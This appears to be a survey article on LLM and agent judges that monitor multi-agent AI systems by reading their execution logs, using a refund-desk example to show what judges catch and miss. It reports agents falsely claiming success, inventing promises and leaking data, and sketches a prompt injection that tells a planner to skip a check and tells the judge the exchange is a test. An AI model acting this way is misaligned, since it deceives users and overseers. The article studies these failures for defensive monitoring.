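# LLM judges and agent judges as monitors of multi-agent AI systems: how they read execution logs, what they catch and what they miss

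## Multi-agent systems, their logs and the judges that read them

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents, each running on a large language model, that exchange messages and share or divide a task. Companies tend to build such systems by adding agents one department at a time. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, give the example of an HR agent that processes new hires and has to coordinate with IT agents that set up accounts and finance agents that set up payroll. Software around the agents records their messages, their calls to outside programs, the results and the timings in an execution log, or trace.

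Logs pile up faster than people can read them, so developers often have a second language model, called a judge, read them and report failures. A monitor is any detector that someone uses to raise alarms about a running or finished system. It can be a judge or a simple rule, such as one that fires when an agent repeats the same call three times.

### A refund desk and its log

Take a shop's refund desk with three agents. A planner reads the customer's request and hands out the work, a policy checker decides whether the shop's rules allow the refund, and a payment agent moves the money. A customer writes that the headphones from order 4417 arrived broken. The log of the run might look like this:

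| Line | Start | Length | Agent | Operation | Input and output | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02:00 | 31 s | Planner | `invoke_agent` | "Headphones arrived broken, order 4417, please refund" | ok |
| 2 | 10:02:03 | 0.4 s | Planner | `execute_tool lookup_order` | 4417 → headphones, paid 80.00 CAD | ok |
| 3 | 10:02:05 | 9 s | Policy checker | `invoke_agent` | "Can we refund broken headphones?" → "Yes, in full" | ok |
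| 4 | 10:02:07 | 0.3 s | Policy checker | `execute_tool get_policy` | electronics → "broken on arrival: full refund" | ok |
| 5 | 10:02:15 | 12 s | Payment agent | `invoke_agent` | "Refund 80.00 on order 4417" → "Done" | ok |
| 6 | 10:02:18 | 1.1 s | Payment agent | `execute_tool issue_refund` | 4417, 80.00 → sent 80.00 USD | ok |
| 7 | 10:02:28 | 3 s | Planner | `chat` | → "Your refund is on its way" | ok |

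Each line is a span, a record of one operation with its start, duration, input and output. Spans nest inside one another. The planner's span in line 1 lasts as long as the whole run, and the policy lookup in line 4 is nested inside the policy checker's span in line 3. *A²E* (2026), which presents an auditing engine for agents, uses these parent–child links to show how one operation led to the next.

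Lines 2, 4 and 6 are tool calls, in which an agent asks ordinary software to do something. The quoted texts are messages. A message that passes work from one agent to another, as in lines 3 and 5, is a handoff. Some logging schemes record a handoff as two spans. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a software team whose log has one span for the planner sending the handoff and another for the coder receiving it. A message lost on the way would leave a send without a matching receive.

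The names in the operation column come from OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, part of an open standard for recording what software does. The conventions, which are still in development, require the name of the operation but make the chat history and the agent's instructions opt-in. A log can therefore follow the standard and still contain none of the text quoted above for a judge to read.

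The free text in agent logs is the main reason to use a language model to read them. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) calls these logs semi-structured because the tracing software fixes the fields, while the contents are mostly free text. A simple rule can check that line 6 took less than five seconds, but it will struggle to check that "Yes, in full" follows from the policy in line 4.

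Real logs are much longer than seven lines. OpenAI's *Tracing*, a page of developer documentation, describes one recorded turn in which a main agent used two helpers. In 97 seconds they produced 3 agent spans, 11 model responses and 10 tool calls, and used 252,468 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, ran five multi-agent applications and typically recorded from tens to a few hundred spans per run. One of those spans was 13,802 characters long.

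### From grading chat answers to monitoring runs

LLM judges were used to grade chatbots before they were used as monitors. Human raters were slow and expensive, and automatic scores mostly compared a text with a reference answer, which works badly for open-ended writing, according to *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026). *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of LLM judges. GPT-4 and 58 expert-level human raters were given the same questions, each with answers from two chat assistants, and picked the better answer. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the humans on 85% of votes, while the humans agreed with each other on 81%.

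The same study found that GPT-4, acting as judge, kept to its choice only 65% of the time when two very similar answers were swapped in order. On ten maths questions, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. It could solve at least some of these problems when asked separately, but the answers it was judging misled it. Giving it a reference solution cut the failures to 3 of 20. The 2023 version of GPT-4 is several generations behind the models of late 2026, so these rates are out of date. A more lasting worry is that a judge reading other agents' explanations of their own work could be misled in the same way.

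In monitoring, a judge usually has no second run to compare with the first, because the refund desk produces one run per request. The shop needs to know whether something went wrong, where it happened and what kind of fault it was. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) defines a verdict with four parts: a flag for unsafe or not, a confidence, the step where the failure occurred and the type of fault. If the desk paid a customer twice, a good verdict would be "unsafe, 0.9, second `issue_refund` call, duplicate payment". A judge can get the flag right and the step wrong, so Wang and colleagues treat detection and diagnosis as separate tasks. Detection means deciding whether a run contains abnormal behaviour. Diagnosis, also called failure attribution, means finding the agent or step responsible for a known failure.

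A judge that reviews a run after it ends has the complete log, but by then the money has left the account. Reviewing during the run could hold the payment before line 6, but the judge would have to work from an unfinished log. OpenAI builds its traces only after a turn ends and offers a separate stream of live events for following work in progress. *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability* (2026) uses one record for review both during and after the run. Its live warnings prompt a closer evaluation, a nudge to the agents or a later analysis, but do not stop the run automatically.

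Research on failure diagnosis is much further along for finished runs than for runs in progress. Wang and colleagues compare nine anomaly-detection methods, four of which can work while the agents are still running, and sixteen failure-diagnosis methods, none of which can. Finding out which agent caused a failure has so far meant waiting for the run to finish.

An LLM judge, as You et al. use the term, reads a fixed input and returns a verdict without gathering further evidence. An agent judge plans and runs its own checks, such as querying the bank to see how much money actually left the account, and uses the results to reach its verdict.

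### Recall, precision and the trouble with agreement

Each answer from a yes-or-no monitor is a true positive, false positive, true negative or false negative. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) gives enough detail to work out how many of each a real judge produced, though it does not name the model. The judge looked for safety violations in 1,000 items from a proprietary test set, each a single model response rather than an agent log.

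| | Judge flags it | Judge passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real violation | 47 | 36 | 83 |
| Sound response | 69 | 848 | 917 |

- **Recall** is the share of real failures that the judge flags: 47 of 83, or 57%.
- **Precision** is the share of the judge's flags that are real failures: 47 of 116, or 41%.
- **The false-alarm rate** is the share of sound cases that the judge flags: 69 of 917, or 7.5%.
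- **The base rate** is the share of all cases that are in fact failures: 83 of 1,000, or 8.3%.

Recall and the false-alarm rate each use a single row of the table, so making failures rarer does not by itself change them. Precision uses both rows. If the same judge were used on a system with fewer failures, it would raise about as many false alarms but catch fewer failures, so its precision would drop.

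This judge agrees with the correct labels on 895 of the 1,000 items (47 plus 848), or about 90%. A judge that never flagged anything would agree on 917. Collot and colleagues tested a second judge on the same items. It caught 63 of the 83 violations, a recall of 76%, but its agreement was lower, at 85%, because it also raised 133 false alarms. Choosing between the two by agreement would therefore favor the judge that misses more violations. In another of their tests, with a base rate of 20%, a judge that missed four out of five failures still agreed with the labels 84% of the time.

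Their remedy is balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of sound cases that the judge correctly passes. The second judge scores higher on this measure. Balanced accuracy weights the two parts equally, but a shop that has to investigate every flagged refund by hand may reasonably give more weight to avoiding false alarms.

We can learn little about monitoring from the 85% agreement in the chatbot study. Zheng and colleagues asked which of two answers was better, and with ties removed a coin toss would have agreed half the time. In a system where one run in a hundred fails, a judge that never reports a failure is right 99% of the time. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance, but it can be very low when failures are rare. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), human experts checking annotations agreed with one another on 92.6%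 of items, with a kappa of only 0.067, because nearly every item was correct. The paper treats this as a quirk of kappa and uses an adjusted measure to confirm that the experts seldom disagreed. That is reasonable, but with so few incorrect items the agreement figure contains almost no information about how well anyone would spot one.

Agreement can also mislead when all the raters miss the same thing, and adjusting for chance does not fix this. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) had four LLM systems look for debt thresholds (financial limits that lenders impose) in company filings, which are single documents rather than logs. Separate Anthropic and OpenAI models then read a sample of 420 filings in full. About 5% of the filings that all four systems had agreed contained no threshold did contain one. These made up an estimated one in eight of all the filings with a threshold,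 so none of the four systems could have a recall above about 88%. Similarly, if a judge and its human raters both overlook a failure, the statistics count it as an agreement.

### What can go wrong at the refund desk

Researchers have compiled long lists of the ways multi-agent systems fail. For monitoring, it helps to start with three broad kinds of failure, because each leaves different evidence.

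Poor work is a mistake an agent makes while the rest of the system works. Suppose the policy in line 4 had allowed a refund of only 85% on broken electronics, but the policy checker had still answered "Yes, in full". The payment agent would send 80.00 instead of the permitted 68.00. Every status in the log would still be "ok", and the customer would get a friendly reply. This is a silent failure, one that raises no error and leaves a plausible result. *trajectory-judge* (2026) tests judges on a very similar simulated support desk, with seven tools and a written procedure that includes refunding exactly the authorised amount.

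Operational faults arise in the system around the agents, such as its tools and handoffs. Suppose `issue_refund` sends the money but its confirmation gets lost, the call times out, and the payment agent tries again as its instructions require. The customer gets two refunds even though no agent reasoned badly. Zhang and colleagues deliberately introduce such faults, including failing or slow tools, corrupted responses and handoffs to the wrong agent, while keeping the model and the task the same. A timeout leaves an error in the log, but a lookup that returns last year's policy does not.

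In a security threat, somebody is working against the system. The customer's message might include a line stating that a manager has approved the refund and that the planner should skip the policy check. If the planner obeys, lines 3 and 4 never appear in the log and the money goes out anyway. This is prompt injection, in which an agent follows text as an order when it should treat it as information. Unlike a broken tool, an attacker who expects a judge can also try to mislead it, for example by adding that the whole exchange is an authorised test.

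The categories overlap. Zhang and colleagues count a bypassed guardrail, meaning a safety check that lets through a request it should block, as an operational fault because they caused it by overriding the check. In a working system, an attacker could produce the same span, so the label depends on a cause that may not be in the log.

The log in the table also contains a failure. Line 2 gives the price as 80.00 Canadian dollars, but line 6 sends 80.00 US dollars, so the customer gets back more than she paid. The planner looked up the price and asked for a refund of that amount. The policy checker answered its question correctly, and the payment agent sent the figure in its instructions, in the currency its tool uses. One could blame the planner for leaving out the currency, or whoever set up the payment tool, but no agent's own log looks wrong. This is a distributed failure, meaning that the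 evidence for it lies in the relation between several agents, steps or sessions, and not in any single one. Poor work, an operational fault or an attack can cause such a failure.

Such failures can also occur when no single agent is at fault. Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, describes a team of three agents with a shared limit of 20 command runs. Each agent had good reasons for each run, but together they used about three times the limit. The team exceeded the limit in all five trials, and in four of five when the agents could see the running total. It stopped doing so once the surrounding software kept the count and refused the twenty-first run. The test was small, with five trials per condition on one task, but it is plausible that the team exceeded the limit because no agent was responsible for it. *Dittany* (2026) describes a less obvious version, in which several agents complete their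 assigned work but part of the user's request goes unanswered.

To find the currency error, a judge has to compare two lines from different agents' logs. Even a very capable judge cannot do this if it reads one agent's log at a time, and a judge with the whole log may still fail to make the comparison.

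## What the judge is shown: final answer, steps or full telemetry

The part of the log that a judge gets to read is its view, and a judge can find only what its view contains. An LLM judge cannot gather more, so it depends on what the developer gives it. At the refund desk, the developer could choose between four views:

| View | What the judge reads | A failure it could reveal | A failure it would hide |
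|---|---|---|---|
| Request and final reply | The customer's message and the answer she gets | A reply that ignores half the request | A refund sent without a policy check |
| Single action | The request and one tool call | A refund on an order she never mentioned | A second refund on the same order |
| Message log | All messages, tool calls and results | A skipped policy check, or dollars of two different countries | Whether an unconfirmed refund went through |
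| Log with timings, errors and environment state | The above, plus durations, error codes and the bank's records | Two payments after a lost confirmation | A wrong policy that every record repeats |

Environment state means the data that the agents' tools can change, such as the bank's records here.

### The request and the final reply

The request and the reply are short, cheap to judge and close to what the customer sees. Hadi Mohammadi's *trajectory-judge*, the study with the simulated support desk, measured how much a judge can find in them. A single scripted agent verified the customer, looked up the order, read the policy, checked eligibility, issued a refund or passed the case on, and replied. The script always follows the procedure, so its 100 runs were correct by construction. Mohammadi then took correct runs, changed one thing in each and replayed the tool calls so the results in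 the log still came from the simulation. This produced 300 faulty runs, 50 of each of six types, and brought the total to 400.

Every faulty run therefore has a clean parent, the correct run from which Mohammadi made it. Comparing the two gives a measure called paired discrimination:

*Δ = (share of faulty runs flagged) − (share of their clean parents flagged)*

A judge that flags every fault and no clean parent scores +1. A judge that flags everything scores 0, and one that flags runs at random scores 0 on average.

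In August 2026 Mohammadi had Qwen2.5, an open model with 14 billion parameters, judge the runs in two ways. The reply-only judge read the request and the final reply. The step judge read the whole log and was told to check each step. Qwen2.5 dates from 2024 and was small even then, so the rates below are weak evidence of how well the frontier models of late 2026 would do.

| Fault | Does the reply change? | Reply-only judge: recall | Reply-only judge: Δ | Step judge: recall | Step judge: Δ |
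|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | No | 34% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Asks for the policy on an invented product | No | 34% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Refunds without checking eligibility | No | 74% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Refunds an unauthorised amount | No | 76% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Stops before resolving the case | Yes | 100% | +0.66 | 96% | +0.96 |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 50% | +0.16 | 18% | +0.18 |

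Four of the six faults leave the reply unchanged, so a judge that sees only the reply receives the same text for the faulty run as for the clean run it was made from. It is therefore equally likely to flag either run, and a more capable model could not change that. In Mohammadi's test, the judge gave the same verdict, confidence and explanation for both runs in all 151 such pairs.

The recall of 34% to 76% on these faults came from the judge's suspicion of certain correct replies. It flagged 13 of 17 clean runs that ended in a full refund, but none of the 50 clean runs in which the agent rightly passed on an expired, non-refundable or mismatched order. Faults that Mohammadi could place only in refund runs therefore seemed easier to catch. When he reran the same prompt in October, on a newer version of the software that serves the model, recall on the four types fell to between 20% and 26%.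 The paired difference was still zero. The judge had never detected these faults, but anyone who looked only at recall would have concluded that it had become much worse at detecting them.

Views do not have to be identical for this limit to matter. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, applies a classical result from statistics to any monitor that reads one log:

*balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ TV(P₀, P₁)*

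P₀ and P₁ are the probability distributions of logs from clean and faulty runs. TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart they are. It is 0 if clean and faulty runs produce the same logs equally often, and 1 if no log could come from both. The formula means that recall minus the false-alarm rate cannot exceed TV. If TV is 0.3, for example, a judge with 40% recall must raise a false alarm on at least 10% of clean runs. This limit holds because a judge in effect picks a set of logs to flag, and TV is by definition the largest possible difference between the shares of faulty and clean runs whose logs fall in the same set.

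Xu tested the limit with a simulated assistant that answers customers' questions about their own records and sometimes leaks another customer's data. If the leaked value is as plausible as the right one, a judge can't detect the leak from the log. Nine language models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, scored about 50% on these cases, which is the best any judge could do.

### One action at a time

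A judge that has to approve actions before they happen may see only one at a time. It can then catch a fault within the action, such as when the payment agent enters the wrong order number, but not a duplicate refund, because the second call looks as proper as the first.

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) compared an LLM judge with human reviewers on conversations with a single food-ordering agent in commercial use. The judge was more likely to catch faults visible in one turn, such as a made-up statistic, than faults that require comparing turns, such as an item in the cart that nobody ordered. The rubric also lacked categories for many of the faults the judge missed, so the narrow view explains only part of the difference.

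*More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (Han, Yan and Zhang, 2026) found that judges separated good plans from bad ones best when they reviewed one or two planned actions at a time. Longer batches, shown without the tool results in between, mostly produced more false rejections.

### The whole message log

When shown the whole log, Mohammadi's step judge flagged all 200 faults that had been invisible in the reply and none of the 100 clean runs. It also named the right step for every fault it detected, except where the agent stopped early and the faulty step was one the agent never took. With only 100 clean runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%, so the test doesn't establish that the judge is reliable in a system where failures are rare.

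In the 50 runs with invented promises, the agent followed the procedure and then ended its reply with one of four made-up sentences. The step judge caught the sentence about a 10-euro voucher in all 8 runs that contained it, but caught the other three sentences in only 1 of 42 runs. In one run, the agent said it had cancelled a subscription, although no subscription appeared in the log. The judge went through all six steps, found that the agent had followed the procedure correctly, and passed the run with a confidence of 0.92.

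The judge could see everything it needed, and its instructions required the reply to assert only what the log supports. In at least 11 of its 41 misses, the judge even mentioned the invented content in its explanation and accepted it. A majority vote of three answers from the same model did not help, because most of the misses appeared in all three. A developer who wants the reply checked against the log should probably make that a separate task, though Mohammadi did not test this.

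He also gave the full log and the same instructions to Llama 3.1 8B, an even smaller open model from 2024. It flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including every clean one. Its recall was 99%, the highest in the study, but its paired discrimination was slightly below zero, so its yes-or-no verdict was useless for telling faulty runs from clean ones. It still named the correct step in 222 of the 297 faulty runs it flagged, so it had evidently picked up something about the faults.

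The step judge and the reply-only judge were given different instructions as well as different material, so Mohammadi tested the two differences separately in October. On the faults that leave the reply unchanged, Qwen2.5 scored +1.00 when it had the full log and was told to check each step. It scored +0.69 with the full log when told to judge only the reply, and about zero with the reply alone when told to check each step. The judge needed the log to detect these faults, and it made more use of the log when told to check each step.

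These faults were injected one per run into a scripted agent's log. Mohammadi also let Qwen2.5 run the desk itself for 60 cases. A rule-based checker, which cannot detect two of the six fault types, found 13 faulty runs, and in all of them the agent had stopped too early. The step judge flagged 6 of the 13, whereas it had caught 44 of 50 injected early stops in the same October tests. The sample is small and the model was judging its own work, but the results suggest that real failures can be considerably harder to spot than injected ones.

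Larger judges have also struggled with complete logs. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied false success, in which an agent claims to have finished a task it has not finished. Most of the runs came from tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which one agent talks to a simulated customer and a program checks the result at the end. False successes made up 616 of the 1,730 failed runs, and nearly half of the failures in airline and retail tasks.

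Advani gave 295 runs to five judges (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini) and measured the judges' performance by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC here is the probability that a judge gives a higher failure score to a randomly chosen false success than to a randomly chosen real success. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. No combination of judge and prompt exceeded 0.65. All five models are well behind the frontier of late 2026, so a newer judge might do better.

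Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved the best result, 0.640, after Advani removed the agent's misleading closing message. The same judge scored 0.576 with the message left in. Adding the official task specification, with a list of the expected actions, produced 0.632, so the extra information was no better than removing the message.

The judges took confident wording in the closing message as evidence of success. Advani compared runs in which the agent falsely claimed success with runs in which it admitted failure. The task was unfinished in both groups, but GPT-4o, Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 rated the runs with confident claims 0.27 to 0.36 higher for completion on a scale from 0 to 1.

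The logs did contain usable clues, since a simple classifier trained on words and word pairs reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks outside its training data. Advani had identified false successes partly by the wording of the last message, which could favour such a classifier. But a version that was never given that message did nearly as well as one given only that message.

Advani's second test is less informative. It used AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated apps for email, payments and shopping. The judges saw the names of the calls an agent had made, and sometimes the task, but not what the calls returned. The best AUROC was 0.54, and Advani concluded that the judges took long, complex sequences of calls as a sign of success. But the test set contained only failed runs. The agent falsely claimed success in half of them and admitted failure in the other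 half. A perfect judge, asked whether the agent had completed the task, would answer no every time and score 0.5, so a score near 0.5 does not mean the judges were unable to recognise failure.

### Timings, errors and the state of the outside world

The clearest evidence of some failures is outside the messages. *MAESTRO* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a toolkit for running multi-agent systems and recording what they do, including errors and timings. About 75% of the recorded failures were silent, meaning the system returned an incomplete answer or a wrong fact. Exceptions, in which the software reports an error, made up 6%, and timeouts 2%. Most of the rest were empty answers.

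Ma and colleagues then had three older models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B, classify failures from the final response and the correct answer, without runtime signals. The models struggled to identify exceptions and timeouts even though they had the correct answer, which a monitor rarely has. If one agent keeps sending a correct answer back for review and the run never ends, the user gets nothing, but a judge that finds the correct answer in the text may count the run as a success.

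The judges also disagreed about how to classify failures. When one system replied that it could not answer because its tools lacked the necessary function, GPT-OSS-120B labelled this an empty answer and Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled it a wrong fact. Of these two labels, *MAESTRO* counts only a wrong fact as a silent failure. The 75% figure therefore depends partly on which model does the labelling, and Ma and colleagues relied mainly on GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model.

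A log can also have the opposite gap, with timings and statuses but no text, as the OpenTelemetry conventions allow. In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) tested what much newer judges can do with such logs. They generated 312 logs of simulated workflows with components for functions such as planning, memory and delegation. In 216 of them, one component chose a reference to the wrong record, and the mistake surfaced only several steps later. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, read each log in six versions.

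With the full log, all five models detected the failures almost perfectly. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 also found the step where the fault began in 97% of cases, while Qwen 3.7 Max found it in 34%. When Zhu and Pu kept only the fields that map directly to OpenTelemetry, detection was still nearly perfect, but no model found the right step in more than 0.5% of cases. The models almost always chose the update that had visibly gone wrong.

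Detection was easy here because each workflow ended with a check that reported the failure. At the refund desk every status is "ok", so a judge given the same thin view would see no sign of the failure. The high scores for finding the decisive step also depend on the simulation. On 218 real failed runs, most from multi-agent systems, the same five models found that step in only 10% to 24% of cases when shown the full log, and in none when the content was hidden.

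Zhu and Pu also built pairs of logs that looked identical to the judge but had faults in different places. The only supportable answer was that the evidence was insufficient, which the instructions allowed. When shown the more detailed of two views of these logs, Claude Opus 5 named a single origin for the fault 12.5% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 44% of the time. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max did so every time. Newer models, like older ones, can't see information left out of their view, and some confidently guess instead of saying the evidence is insufficient.

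Signals from the surrounding software can make up for some of a judge's weaknesses. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) compares a judge with a monitor that tracks signals such as delays, retries and changes in the text from step to step. The judge detected goal drift, where an agent strays from its task, perfectly, but scored only 0.18 on corrupted context, where bad data gets into the text the agent works from. The monitor scored 1.00 on corrupted context but did badly on drift. The monitor was also limited by the data it received. An early version was not given the tool results, so its text analysis could not catch corrupted ones.

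Showing the judge normal runs for reference can also help. Zhang and colleagues put faults into five multi-agent applications and found that reference runs improved detection of overfull context by up to 55 points, but did not improve detection of bypassed guardrails.

The environment state is the best evidence of what the agents did to the outside world. The program that grades tau2-bench compares the final state with the expected one, so a confident closing message does not affect the result. But the final state can be correct even when the process was faulty. In 175 of Mohammadi's 300 faulty runs, the customer still got the right refund or the agent rightly passed the case on. A check of the final state would have missed the faults in all 175, including refunds issued without an eligibility check. A judge needs to see the steps to catch these faults. It also needs the environment state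 to catch a payment that the log does not confirm.

### The cost of a longer view

All this seems to favour giving the judge everything, but long logs have costs of their own. Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, compared three views directly. Single agents running on small open models attempted tasks, some of which were impossible because, for example, a required file was unavailable. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, had to pick out final reports that falsely implied success. They always saw the task and the files involved. The table gives each judge's AUROC, averaged over three agent models:

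| View | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Final answer and last 30% of the log | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Full log | 0.77 | 0.83 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 benefited from seeing the last part of the log but gained nothing from the rest. GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse with the full log than with the final answer alone. On runs of one agent, Qwen3-8B, GPT-4o-mini's score dropped from 0.79 to 0.72. Xu and colleagues suspect that tool errors, drafts and irrelevant reasoning distracted the judges, but they did not test this. Both judges are well behind the best models of late 2026, and newer models may handle long inputs better.

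In these tasks, the last steps usually showed whether the agent had done what the user asked, but relying on them alone would be risky elsewhere. In the refund desk's log, the last 30% is roughly lines 6 and 7. A judge shown only those lines would see the payment of 80.00 US dollars but not the price in Canadian dollars, so it would miss the error. Cutting a log by position only works if the developer knows where the evidence tends to be. Reorganising the log may be safer. Zhang and colleagues made their long multi-agent logs manageable by using a compact, structured version.

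Evidence can also go unused even when it is in view. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examines 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, annotated with help from AI tools. In most of these runs, the log already contained evidence that would have prevented the failure if the agents or the software around them had acted on it.

Xu's leaked-data test suggests why judges overlook evidence. In its easiest version, the leaked value is the wrong type, as when the assistant gives "O+" as a customer's delivery address. A 20-line program caught every such leak without a false alarm, but the nine language models averaged only 61% balanced accuracy. When Xu told them to check whether the value was the right kind for the field, their average rose from 59% to 84%, while on the leaks that no judge could detect it stayed at about 50%.

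## How a rubric turns a log into a verdict

When Xu told judges to check whether a value was the right kind for its field, that one instruction served as a rubric. A rubric is the set of written criteria and categories that a judge must apply, and most are much longer. At the refund desk, getting from a log to an alarm could take seven steps:

1. The developer writes instructions that describe the refund desk and ask for any failures in one finished run.
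2. The developer adds the categories, each with a definition of what counts and what does not.
3. The developer adds a few examples from old runs that people have already labelled.
4. Software inserts the log, or whatever part of it the judge's view includes.
5. The judge reads the log and compares it with each definition.
6. The judge returns its findings in a fixed format, such as a category, a line number and a quotation.
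7. Ordinary software reads those fields and applies a rule to decide whether to alert someone.

The language model only reads the log and reports what it finds. A correct observation may not affect the verdict if no category fits it or the alarm rule doesn't take it into account.

*Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a judge that evaluates a run in one call. It returns a structured report with rubric scores, the steps where the run may have gone wrong, the types of failure and a root cause. Developers can then count the failure types across many runs to find recurring failures.

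### A sample rubric

A short rubric for the refund desk might look like this:

| Category | Flag the run if | Do not flag it if | What the software does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing check | `issue_refund` runs before the policy checker has approved a refund on that order | No money left the account | Alerts a person |
| Wrong amount | The amount or currency in `issue_refund` differs from what the policy allows on the price in `lookup_order` | The difference is a cent or less | Alerts a person |
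| Duplicate refund | Two `issue_refund` calls on one order could both have paid out | The first call returned a clear refusal | Alerts a person |
| Unsupported reply | The reply reports an action or makes a promise that nothing in the log supports | The sentence is only a courtesy | Adds the run to a weekly review |
| Other | Something else went wrong, which the judge must describe | | Adds the run to a weekly review |

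For the log with the currency error, a good judge would return something like this:

```
category:  wrong amount
lines:     2, 6
evidence:  "paid 80.00 CAD"; "sent 80.00 USD"
```

The definition of a wrong amount mentions currency and lists the tool calls to compare. With a vaguer definition, such as "the refund is incorrect", the judge would have to come up with that comparison on its own.

*DRACO* (2026), a method for training agents, includes advice for a language model that writes rubrics. Each item should test one thing, allow only a pass or a fail, contain everything the judge needs, and exclude errors that another item covers. Avoiding overlap is the hardest. If the payment agent retries after a timeout and sends the refund in US dollars both times, the run fits both "duplicate refund" and "wrong amount".

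When categories overlap, software that keeps only one per failure can produce misleading counts. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, had Claude Sonnet 5 look for several kinds of failure in maths solutions, each written by a single model. Half of the 1,546 failed solutions showed evidence of more than one kind. A program then gave each solution the first category that matched. One category, in which the model notices a detail and then drops or misuses it, made up between 26.4% and 76.4% of failures, depending on the order in which the program tested the categories. The judge's findings were the same each time. A developer who wants to know which failure is most common should therefore let the judge report several categories per run.

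### How experts built the MAST categories

The refund rubric covers failures that are easy to imagine in advance. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) investigates which failures actually happen. Six experts read 150 logs from five open-source multi-agent systems, mostly doing programming and maths. The logs averaged more than 15,000 lines, and each expert spent over 20 hours on them. The experts started without a list of categories, labelled whatever had gone wrong, compared labels across logs and continued until new logs showed no new kinds of failure. They turned these labels into the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, or MAST.

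Three annotators then tested whether different people would apply the categories in the same way. They measured this with Cohen's kappa:

*κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)*

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which two raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Suppose two raters each find a certain failure in 20% of logs. By chance they would both say yes in 4% of logs and both say no in 64%, so pₑ is 68%. If they agree on 84%, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

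In each round, the annotators independently labelled five logs, discussed their disagreements and revised the list by changing definitions and by adding, merging or removing categories. They spent about ten hours settling disagreements over three rounds. The list shrank from 18 failure modes to 14, and average kappa in the final rounds was 0.88.

This shows that people can learn to apply the categories consistently, but the three annotators had discussed the definitions with each other and labelled only 15 logs. A newcomer given the same written definitions might agree with them less. In another round, on two systems not used to build the list, human agreement was still 0.79.

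The table lists the 14 modes in three groups. The last column gives each mode's share of the failures an LLM judge later flagged in 1,642 logs.

| Group | Failure mode | What happens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task specification | An agent ignores a requirement of the task | 11.8% |
| | Disobeying the role specification | An agent acts outside its role | 1.5% |
| | Step repetition | Agents needlessly repeat finished steps | 15.7% |
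| | Loss of conversation history | An agent loses recent context and returns to an earlier state | 2.8% |
| | Unaware of termination conditions | Agents do not recognise when to stop | 12.4% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Conversation reset | A dialogue restarts without good reason | 2.2% |
| | Failure to ask for clarification | An agent acts on unclear or incomplete information | 6.8% |
| | Task derailment | Agents drift away from the goal | 7.4% |
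| | Information withholding | An agent does not share something that others need | 0.85% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | An agent disregards what another has told it | 1.9% |
| | Reasoning–action mismatch | An agent's action does not follow from its reasoning | 13.2% |
| Task verification | Premature termination | The run ends before the work is complete | 6.2% |
| | No or incomplete verification | Agents skip all or part of a check | 8.2% |
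| | Incorrect verification | Agents check the work but do it badly | 9.1% |

The refund desk's currency error would fit at least three of these failure modes. The planner left out the currency, the payment agent did not ask which one applied, and no agent compared the payment with the price. Cemri and colleagues found correlations of up to 0.63 between failure modes with similar symptoms, and warned that an automated judge may confuse their causes.

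The share for information withholding could be low because agents seldom withhold information, or because the judge seldom notices when they do. The judge could miss it because an agent that fails to mention something leaves no line in the log to point to.

### How well the judge matched the experts

The judge was OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024 that is far behind the frontier of late 2026. Cemri and colleagues gave it the log and the 14 definitions, with or without examples from logs that people had labelled. They then compared its answers with the experts' labels on logs they had held back:

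| Judge | Accuracy | Recall | Precision | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 without examples | 89% | 62% | 68% | 0.58 |
| o1 with examples | 94% | 77% | 83% | 0.77 |

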